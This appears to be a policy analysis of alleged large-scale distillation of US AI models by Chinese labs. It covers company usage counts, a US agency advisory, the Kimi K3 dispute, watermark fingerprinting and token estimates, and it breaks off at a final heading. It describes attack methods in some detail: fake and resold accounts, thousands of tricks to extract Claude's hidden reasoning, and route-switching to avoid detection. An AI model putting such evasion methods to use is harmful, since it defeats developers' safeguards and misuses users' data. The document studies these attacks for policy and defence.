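# Acting on suspected AI capability extraction before the evidence is complete

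## What AI capability extraction is and what governments do not know about it

AI capability extraction is the large-scale, unauthorized use of one developer's AI model to train another developer's model. The extracting developer sends the stronger model many questions, usually through disguised accounts, and trains its own model to imitate the answers. US companies have accused Chinese developers of doing this since early 2025, and three US security agencies made the same accusation in September 2026. The underlying method, distillation, is common and has many legitimate uses. Writers also call extraction "adversarial distillation", "illicit distillation" or "distillation attacks".

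Governments care about capability extraction because the United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and a developer short of chips can use answers from another company's model to save some computing. The US government has a good deal of evidence that extraction happens, but nobody has measured how much it improved the Chinese models, and the government has to decide what to do in the meantime.

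### How distillation works

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. This phase takes a great deal of computing power and gives the model its general knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines the model, mainly with two techniques. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good answers to problems. Reinforcement learning has the model attempt problems on its own and rewards successful attempts, so that it learns strategies that work.

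In distillation, one AI model, the teacher, supplies training material for another, the student. Helen Toner (2026), who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, traces the technique in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. In the traditional form, according to the legal commentator Bahrad Sokhansanj (2026) in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, the student often trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible outputs. In the cruder version now in dispute, a developer prompts the teacher and trains the student on the pairs of prompts and answers.

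Companies count this traffic in exchanges, each made up of one request and its answer, and measure the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. One exchange may hold a few dozen tokens or many thousands, so a count of exchanges gives only a rough idea of how much material a student model received. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports 16 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that these contained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

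A university project from November 2024 shows the procedure on a small scale. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, started from answers collected from o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time. They picked about 5,000 in which o1 reviewed its own work and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them into Chinese, which gave them 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in the two languages. They used these pairs for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. The model's score rose from 81.6 to 88.0 and from 77.2 to 87.2 on two sets of general questions, but fell from 69.1 to 62.7 on a Chinese test of factual accuracy. The o1 answers dealt only with mathematics, so they probably taught the model a way of working through a question but few new facts.

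In a separate experiment, the same team trained a mathematical version of Qwen on tens of thousands of o1 answers. It solved 13 of 30 problems from a hard American school competition, while two models in OpenAI's o1 series, o1-preview and o1-mini, solved 12 and 21. The one-problem lead over o1-preview means little, but on this one test a university group with an existing model and a modest number of answers had roughly matched a product that OpenAI had announced about ten weeks earlier.

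The most useful answers for training a student model include the teacher model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step text it produces before its answer. The student can learn from the trace how to reach a result as well as what the result is. Many US developers hide these traces for that reason, and extractors look for ways to get them anyway. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), one lab tested more than twelve thousand requests, each with a different trick for getting Claude, Anthropic's model, to reveal its reasoning, and then built a larger campaign on the few tricks that worked. This was new information in September. Two months earlier, Sokhansanj had written that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning.

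A developer can also use the teacher model to grade its student's work. Reinforcement learning requires a grade for each attempt, and some attempts are much harder to grade than others. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts checking a simple sum, which any model can do, with judging whether a program has moved an entire codebase into another programming language without breaking a feature. A developer that lacks a good enough judge can send its student's attempts to a stronger foreign model and use the grades as rewards. According to the same report, a developer can also ask the teacher to invent new training tasks or to remove errors and duplicates from data the developer already holds. A grade may be only a few tokens long and still be more useful to the student than a page of prose, which is another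 reason to be careful with raw counts.

The capabilities a student model gains can spread beyond its developer. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, three of the Chinese companies accused of extraction, have released open-weight models. They publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it. CNAS points out that other Chinese developers can then distil freely from the published model without using an American service.

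### Where ordinary distillation ends

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its large Gemini models into the smaller, faster Gemini Flash series, OpenAI offers tools that let business customers train custom versions of its models, and academics distil commercial models for research. Toner describes the academic practice as largely accepted as long as researchers do not aim to build a commercial competitor. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had to some extent distilled the models of its competitor OpenAI, and added that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

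Technique alone cannot distinguish extraction from legitimate distillation, so definitions of extraction depend on conduct. Anthropic defines it as a campaign that is industrial in scale, covert, and not authorised by the model's owner. CNAS adds that the resulting model must be for a foreign adversary or an entity under an adversary's jurisdiction. An American company that secretly distilled a rival's model on a huge scale would therefore meet Anthropic's definition but not CNAS's. China's Ministry of Commerce has seized on this difference. According to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026), its spokesperson called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard, since American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models.

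It is hard to tell extraction from ordinary use by looking at a single request. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and set out its full reasoning, and thousands of honest customers might write something similar. Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of that prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The Shanghai project with its 10,750 pairs is at the harmless end, since its researchers published what they had done and cited OpenAI's terms of use. Chinese developers themselves find the boundary between such a project and a network of fake accounts unclear. Some of them had asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models stops and organised collection starts, a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters, according to Khaleej Times'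 *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

Extraction also differs from stealing a model. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, which for a leading system probably fill a file of several terabytes. A thief who copied that file would have the whole model and could run it the same day and modify it freely. An extractor has no access to the weights and sees only the text that the teacher model returns. It still needs a model of its own, the computing power to pre-train it, and engineers who know how to use the answers. Toner says the benefit is that a developer can speed up or skip certain phases of development. Huang and colleagues also warned that a student trained this way is limited by what its teacher can do, and that a developer that relies on the method may stop inventing its own.

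Extraction can still do harm, but the phrase "model theft", common in Washington, overstates what an extractor gets. Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its capabilities, so the extent of the loss is clear. An extractor gets some fraction of them, and a government would most like to know how large that fraction is.

### Volume, transfer and harm

A government deciding how to respond faces three unknowns, and they are in very different states.

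Companies have measured part of the volume of extraction. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese labs in February 2026, and later more than 151 million to Alibaba alone between May and July. These counts cover only the campaigns that a company has caught on its own service, and they depend on its judgement about which traffic belongs to a campaign and which comes from ordinary customers. Cloud providers such as Amazon also sell access to the same models and promise customers not to share prompts and answers with the model's developer, so the developer cannot see some of the traffic.

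Transfer is the part of a student model's ability that it would not have had, or would have had only later, without extraction. Hardly anyone has measured it. The direct test is to train the same model twice, once with the extracted answers and once without, and compare the two. But only the Chinese developer has the starting model and the rest of the data, and CNAS estimates that training runs at the relevant scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

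Without a measurement of how much distillation contributes to Chinese developers' progress, opinions differ widely. NSA, CISA and FBI's joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. Toner had told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary reason Chinese developers keep up. People familiar with those developers' operations told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has denied that the improvements in its Kimi K3 came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

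The harm from extraction is its effect on a state's security or its position against rivals, and nobody can estimate it without first having some idea of how much capability was transferred. Suppose a military unit uses a Chinese model whose developer trained it partly on Claude's answers. If the developer would have finished an equally good model in the same month without them, extraction has added nothing to what the unit can do. If the answers sped up development by a year, the unit has the model a year earlier because of extraction. The model and its user are the same in both cases, but the harm attributable to extraction ranges from none to serious.

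Some damage occurs whether or not capabilities are transferred. Anthropic describes access keys stolen from real businesses, accounts that proxy services opened with stolen credit cards, and private conversations that Chinese labs forwarded to Claude without telling the people who wrote them. These acts harm companies and their customers, and ordinary fraud and privacy law can apply to at least some of them. Evidence of fraud does not, however, establish whether extraction threatens a state.

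### Events from early 2025 to November 2026

In early 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each described distillation campaigns against their services, Anthropic on 23 February. On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and on 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, that accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns". *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba illicitly distilled its models* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) covers a June letter in which Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. In July US Commerce Department officials raised the matter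 with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List placements would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation. The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory, which named six Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected it on 9 September, and on 10 September Anthropic described campaigns by seven Chinese labs. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that covers certain overseas data centres supplying large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China.

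### The disagreement

CNAS and Sokhansanj, both published before the agencies' advisory, accept that Chinese developers have extracted answers on a very large scale and that nobody has established how much the developers gained from it. They disagree about whether the volume of extraction can justify sanctions and export controls before a government knows what the models trained on those answers learned. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that policymakers "cannot wait for complete information" and that the evidence in hand was enough to treat extraction as a significant strategic threat. Sokhansanj wrote in July that "restraint is warranted" until research shows how much distillation contributes to the danger, while supporting legal action against fraudulent access and the exchange of threat information between companies.

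## Establishing that extraction is happening and who is behind it

To accuse a particular company of extraction, a government has to show that someone collected a model's answers in bulk without permission, that the company was behind the collection, and that it trained a model on the answers. US developers can see the collection on their own servers and can often trace it to a company. Evidence of the training is thinner because it takes place on the accused company's computers, where outsiders cannot watch it.

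### Company usage records

Anthropic has published more detail than any other US developer. In February 2026 it gave a count for each of the three labs it accused, and in September it did so for five of seven. Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. According to Lawfare, an attack on Google's Gemini involved 100,000 queries.

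| Reported by | Accused developer | Exchanges | Period | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | about 24,000 across all three labs |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | (as above) |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | (as above) |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 | two pools, one of nearly 5,000 |
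| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July 2026 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 | not given |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | more than 1,500 |
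| Google, February 2026 | not given | 100,000 queries | not given | not given |

Anthropic counted DeepSeek's traffic for only two weeks, which makes its total look small beside Alibaba's. In that time DeepSeek sent about 860,000 requests a day, more than half of Alibaba's average and over three times Moonshot's. At that pace it would have sent more than 79 million between May and July, but Anthropic did not say whether DeepSeek kept it up. Some of the 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in its June letter to two senators are probably also in the 151 million it reported in September, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

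Anthropic linked accounts to companies by comparing IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other US companies had seen the same actors on their own services. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and metadata from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The dates of the MiniMax traffic matched the company's public product plans, and Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

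The most persuasive evidence from September is that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded their own customers' questions to Claude. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests from people who thought they were using its Kimi model. One of them, whom Anthropic judged likely to have links to the Chinese military, had asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. Another, an engineer, had exposed passwords belonging to several large Chinese companies. It is hard to see how so many questions meant for Kimi could have reached Anthropic unless Moonshot or an intermediary sent them, whereas large volumes of similar prompts can have innocent explanations.

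These forwarded requests also show why the counts are a poor measure of training data. Anthropic counted each one as an exchange whether or not Moonshot kept the answer, and it established only that Moonshot had saved at least some of the answers. Zhipu used most of its more than 3 million exchanges over ten days to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba used Claude both to collect answers and to help build its internal software for developing models. All of this broke Anthropic's rules, because it does not sell Claude in China, but a Chinese programmer who asks Claude to fix some code is not training a rival model by doing so.

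Anthropic can also attribute requests to the wrong company, because Chinese developers often buy access from resellers that serve many customers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. Some of the accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Some of the resellers' customers are presumably students or programmers who want Claude for their own work and cannot buy it directly. A business testing its own AI product may also send thousands of near-identical prompts for legitimate reasons. Anthropic gave no error rate for its attributions in either disclosure, so nobody outside the company knows how often it makes these mistakes.

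### Why the counts are a minimum

Errors of this kind can inflate a count, but the total volume of unauthorised traffic is probably well above what companies have published. Developers that extract answers hide behind intermediaries and false identities and spread their requests over many accounts. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests passed through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six requests per account per day, which is less than many ordinary customers send. Alibaba's campaign was much easier to notice because at its peak more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 850 each. A company that detects only the busy accounts will undercount the traffic.

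Some extraction creates no new traffic. SenseTime, another of the labs Anthropic named, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Anthropic could not have linked those conversations to SenseTime when they took place, because the people having them were someone else's customers.

Blocking accounts has not ended the activity either. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a congressional committee found that Chinese users and firms kept their access through resellers and overseas intermediaries after US developers tightened their controls. The committee also found that two public collections of software for relaying requests had been copied and modified about 11,000 times. That number is weak evidence of extraction, since anyone in China who wants to use a US model can use the same software.

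If the attributions are mostly right, the published counts are a minimum for unauthorised traffic on the services concerned. The amount of material used in training could be lower, because the counts include forwarded customer requests and cleaning work.

All the companies that supplied these figures compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic has consistently supported export controls on chips, and its February disclosure argued that extraction strengthened the case for them. American developers also benefit if customers and governments see Chinese models as copies. Outsiders must take most of the evidence on trust because the underlying records are private. Still, Anthropic gave dates, methods and numbers of accounts that the accused companies could contradict. It also weakened its own case by admitting that it could not precisely quantify the labs' gains, which Jacob Klein, who leads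 its threat intelligence work, described to Fox News as substantial. Klein said the company could say with confidence that "they distilled us at scale."

### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote in their joint advisory of 8 September that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok among the targets. Their figures were cautious, since Lambert estimated that Anthropic's first 16 million exchanges alone came to at least 150 billion tokens.

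For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two companies they discussed at most length, the agencies listed the US models involved, approximate dates and the skills targeted. They published no account records or request counts and did not explain how they had linked either company to the extraction. The only document they cited on DeepSeek was the company's technical report, for a training cost they called misleading. Agencies often withhold such details to protect their sources, and these agencies wrote the advisory mainly to warn US companies and recommend defences.

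The advisory gives too little detail for readers to tell how much of it is independent evidence. The agencies named StepFun, which Anthropic has not accused, so they probably drew on more than Anthropic's records. But both the agencies and Anthropic reported that Z.AI had targeted Claude Opus 4.8, and if the agencies learned that from Anthropic, their report adds no new evidence for it.

The agencies hedged their claim about Beijing, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". They stated most of their other claims as fact, including two about training that have little support in the public record.

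According to the agencies, DeepSeek distilled twelve US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve models came out.

| US model's release | Models on the agencies' list | DeepSeek versions they could have helped train |
|---|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o, possibly "GPT-4 Mini" | original V3 and R1 |
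| February to June 2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, probably "GPT-4 Nano" | revised V3 (March 2025), revised R1 (May 2025), V3.1 (August 2025) |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.1 and V3.2 (December 2025) |

OpenAI has not sold models called exactly "GPT-4 Mini" or "GPT-4 Nano". The agencies presumably meant GPT-4o mini (July 2024) or GPT-4.1 mini (April 2025) by the first name, and GPT-4.1 nano (April 2025) by the second.

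Later versions of DeepSeek's models explain much of the mismatch. DeepSeek kept using the names R1 and V3 for revised models throughout 2025, and the agencies may have meant all of them. Even so, their end date of mid-2025 is wrong, because three of the models did not exist yet. Amazon made Claude Opus 4.1 available to its cloud customers on 5 August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Somebody probably combined records from different periods under one heading. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but it weakens the list as evidence about the original R1, the release that first alarmed Washington. Only OpenAI's older models could have contributed to the original R1.

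The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could use without deception. It also lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana separately, although these are two names for the same Google image model. The list appears to be compiled from usage records, and a model's presence on it does not show that the use was improper.

### Whether Fable 5 trained Kimi K3

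The agencies also wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest widely available model, to train Kimi K3. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026 and described it as competitive with Fable 5, according to Fortune's *Moonshots Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026). Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. He cited information held by the US government and said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection, according to The Insider's Russian news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

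In a reply on X, Moonshot employee Randy Xian joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). But Anthropic had first released Fable on 9 June (MacRumors, 2026, *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model*). Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw it, and it returned on 1 July. Moonshot could therefore have collected Fable's answers on about 18 days before K3's launch, and it could have had the June answers for five weeks.

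Xian's joke also addresses a claim the agencies did not make. A developer can use another model's answers in supervised fine-tuning, which comes after the long pre-training phase. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* puts the usual size of such a dataset at around a million prompts. At 10,000 tokens per answer and Fable's price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers would cost about $500,000. At its average rate of 250,000 requests a day to Claude, Moonshot could have collected them in four days.

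The bigger obstacle is the time needed for the later stages. Lambert describes fine-tuning on a first set of answers as the start of a long process, in which the developer generates and filters more data and then refines the model with extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact" on K3 as a teacher, though it could help later models. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees and thinks distillation from Claude, probably largely from Fable, is part of the explanation for K3 but nowhere near all of it.

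Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, does little to support the agencies' account. It named Fable as a target only in the case of Zhipu, which gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded its results. Anthropic wrote that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacks, for instance about requests that passed through a cloud provider. On the public evidence, Moonshot very probably used Claude's answers to develop its models, but its use of Fable for K3 remains unproven.

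### What Chinese documents show

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for evidence, independently of the companies and agencies making the accusations. Khaleej Times carried the results in November. Chinese researchers described using US models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems. Companies had developed software to automate the process, and specialist workers prepared the material for training.

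Some of the documents come from an accused company. In April 2025 Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating several AI agents on a programming problem, then using those plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

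These papers are strong evidence that Chinese developers train on the answers of US models, because the people who did the training wrote them. They are weak evidence of covert campaigns, because researchers publish methods they expect to be acceptable and would not describe a network of fake accounts in a patent application. In its paper, Alibaba effectively admits to much less than Anthropic accuses it of. The paper also does not settle whether Alibaba broke an agreement, since OpenAI's ban on using its output to develop competing models has exceptions.

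### Traces in the student model

An investigator who cannot see a developer's records can examine the finished model for signs of which model it learned from. The crudest sign is that it gives the other model's name as its own. Soon after K3's release, users reported that it had introduced itself as Claude. The Insider reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested this systematically and found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. According to Lambert, a model trained to predict another model's text word by word also learns habits that appear often in that text, including the name.

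But a model can pick up the name from the many conversations with Claude on the public internet, or from another distilled model. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, a later LessWrong post, applied the method of *Personascope*, a set of tools for studying the characters that models adopt, and found little else of Claude's personality in K3. Instructing K3 to act as Claude did not change its style or behaviour. Its responses to safety questions resembled Claude's, but so did those of other Western models. Any Claude material in K3's training had apparently blended into a single Kimi character. The name a model gives itself is therefore a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of extraction.

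A more rigorous method requires the teacher's owner to act in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of marking a model's answers so that a student trained on them carries the mark. The owner uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens at each point in a text into a "green" list and the rest. The teacher then chooses green tokens slightly more often. Readers don't notice the change, but a student trained on enough of the answers also learns a weak preference for green tokens.

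To test a suspect model, the owner gives it *n* pieces of text and measures how likely it is to continue each one with a green token. A model that has never trained on the marked answers should do so at the rate set by the size of the green list, γ. If the average observed rate, *g*, is higher, the owner can calculate an upper limit on the probability that chance alone would produce such a result:

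p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

With 10,000 pieces of text, a preference one percentage point above γ gives p ≈ 0.14, which is weak evidence. A preference two points above γ gives p ≈ 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, dialogue and programming. On a set of school mathematics problems, their method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an older marking technique that left the teacher's answers equally good. At a threshold of 0.01, an investigator would wrongly accuse up to one innocent model in a hundred. An investigator who tested 50 innocent models at that threshold could have about a 40 per cent chance of accusing at least one, so a single positive result from a wide search is weak evidence.

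Marking a teacher model's answers cannot help with answers collected before the marking began. Even a clear result shows only that a student model was trained on marked answers, which its developer may have found in a public dataset or bought from a reseller. Xu and colleagues wrote that companies accusing rivals of distillation currently lack statistically sound ways to prove it, and that most methods for checking whether a particular text was in a large model's pre-training data do little better than guessing.

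Other tests need no preparation. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 open-weight models of known origin and recorded each model's 20 most likely next tokens. The more two models' lists overlapped, the more closely related the models should be. A pair of models from the same family scored higher than a pair from different families about 86 per cent of the time.

It was less reliable at identifying a model's exact origin. Wu and colleagues tested it on five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, each built on a published model from Alibaba or Meta. The correct starting model ranked first in one case and second in the other four. They presented their scores as reference ranges for groups of models and warned against using them as thresholds for judging a particular pair.

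Wu and colleagues also found that models trained on identical data from different starting points were, on average, slightly more alike than models were to the published models they were built on. Two developers who train on the same public text can therefore end up with similar models without either copying the other. Wu and colleagues were looking for starting models and shared data, and did not test whether a student had learned from a closed model such as Claude. An investigator can use such a similarity score to decide where to look, but the score cannot by itself support an accusation of extraction.

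### Replies from the accused companies and Beijing

Moonshot has publicly denied that distillation explains K3's improvements. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it reported Anthropic's accusations in February, and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters about its researchers' paper. The Chinese government has called American companies' complaints groundless, and its Ministry of Commerce rejected the September advisory. In private, at the July talks in Chengdu, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique but told US officials they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments.

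Shen reported that some AI experts outside the accused companies also objected to the White House's claims about K3, calling them "political" and "reckless" and pointing out that a model's output is not copyrighted. The copyright objection concerns whether extraction is legal, not whether it happened.

Most of these replies concern whether distillation is legitimate or how much it contributed. None explains why questions meant for Kimi arrived at Anthropic, or who ran the accounts that sent them. This silence is only weak evidence of guilt, because a company threatened with sanctions has good legal reasons to say little.

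### Grading the claims

US intelligence agencies have a standard vocabulary for evidence of this uneven quality. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets their analytic standards, assigns probability ranges to common phrases. "Roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99. Analysts separately state their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how good the information behind a judgement is. High confidence usually requires good information from several sources, while low confidence means the information is scanty, doubtful or fragmentary.

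The agencies' advisory was a security warning, and CISA is not an intelligence agency, so "likely" in the advisory may not have the exact meaning the directive gives it. Anthropic's "high confidence" in its attributions reflects the company's own judgement. The public evidence supports roughly these grades for the main claims.

| Claim | Likelihood | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers have trained models on US models' answers | almost certain | high | their own researchers have published papers describing it |
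| Chinese developers have run covert campaigns against US models | almost certain | high | several US companies, a congressional committee and three agencies report them |
| Anthropic attributed its counted traffic to the right labs | very likely | moderate | detailed records, but private ones, and labs share resellers |
| DeepSeek trained the original R1 on US models' answers | likely | low | OpenAI accused it, but most models on the agencies' list came out later |
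| Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's answers | roughly even chance | low | the time was short and Anthropic did not report it |

A government with classified information might grade some of these claims differently.

By September 2026 the Chinese government almost certainly knew that Chinese companies were distilling American models and that the US objected. US officials had raised their complaints directly in July, and some Chinese developers had been asking the industry regulator what was allowed. The agencies' accusation that Beijing was aware covers campaigns going back to late 2024, but there is little public evidence that it knew about the earlier ones. In January 2026 eight Chinese government agencies published a manufacturing policy that supports distillation, but the government documents Reuters reviewed do not tell companies to distil American models. To hold the Chinese state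 responsible, a government would need evidence that Beijing ordered or supported the campaigns, not just that it knew about them.

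## Estimating how much capability the extraction transfers

If Anthropic attributed the traffic to the right labs, its counts of exchanges are a starting point for estimating how much the labs' models improved. Analysts can convert the counts into amounts of text and compare those with published figures for how much text several developers needed for the same kind of training.

### From exchanges to tokens

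Lambert made the estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Anthropic's first 16 million exchanges in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, 2026), a February newsletter essay. The same factors, about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, turn the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba into trillions of tokens:

151 million × 9,400 ≈ 1.4 trillion

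151 million × 25,000 ≈ 3.8 trillion

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that DeepSeek's entire supervised fine-tuning set for R1 contained 6.4 billion tokens, according to CNAS. The table compares the larger campaigns with that figure.

| Lab and date of Anthropic's disclosure | Tokens, by Lambert's factors | Multiple of R1's fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 1.4 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
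| Moonshot, February | 32 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax, February | 120 to 325 billion | 19 to 51 |
| DeepSeek, September | 110 to 300 billion | 18 to 47 |
| Moonshot, September | 220 to 575 billion | 34 to 90 |
| Alibaba, September | 1.4 to 3.8 trillion | 220 to 590 |

CNAS wrote in June that the February total, even divided among three labs, would exceed R1's set "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would be 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The labs' shares were also unequal, and DeepSeek's was smaller than R1's set. By September, every lab in the table was well above the size of R1's set.

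Other developers' figures support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, or 800,000 examples of some 5,000 tokens each, to pass R1's skills on to smaller models. The Allen Institute used 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its open model Olmo 3, and Lambert, who worked on it, thinks 200 billion would be reasonable. Alibaba's total is at least seven times Lambert's figure. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used the material for three successive versions of its Qwen models, which accounts for some of the excess. Even so, Alibaba probably collected more than it could use, and beyond that point a higher token count is not evidence of greater gains.

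Lambert's factor also fits some traffic much better than the rest. In its main pipeline, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, then saved the result as fine-tuning data. Such an answer could plausibly be 10,000 tokens long. The factor fits cleaning and grading requests less well, and Zhipu ran 770,609 exchanges through a single cleaning step in ten days. In agentic work, where a model carries out a task over many steps, each new request usually repeats the whole conversation so far, so the same text can be sent dozens of times.

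Good answers don't improve a student model at a fixed rate. Lambert calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact" and reports that researchers have often seen answers from a particular teacher model make a student worse. Two open projects, Olmo and OpenThoughts, had great trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest available models as teachers, and Lambert says the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising model. An answer the student could already have produced adds little, however long it is.

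### The experiment that outsiders cannot run

Training one model twice, with and without the extracted answers, would largely establish how much capability the extraction transferred, but only the Chinese developer has the starting model and the rest of the data. CNAS adds that the extracted answers are spread across several American hosts, and cites Epoch AI's projection that such training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. The result might also go out of date quickly, because CNAS expects the effect of using another developer's model as a grader to differ greatly between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million.

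Estimating what extraction transferred is also difficult because Claude's answers should be compared with the best substitute the lab could have found, and only the lab knows what that was. A lab that lost access to Claude could question OpenAI's open-weight models, other Chinese models or its own earlier ones, or it could pay experts to write solutions. Assuming that it would have trained without any replacement for Claude's answers would therefore exaggerate the transfer.

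The Chinese labs' engineers are in a much better position to estimate this. Testing what a batch of data adds to a small model is routine work, and they have probably done it with Claude's answers many times. If so, they appear not to have shared the results.

### How far behind Chinese models are

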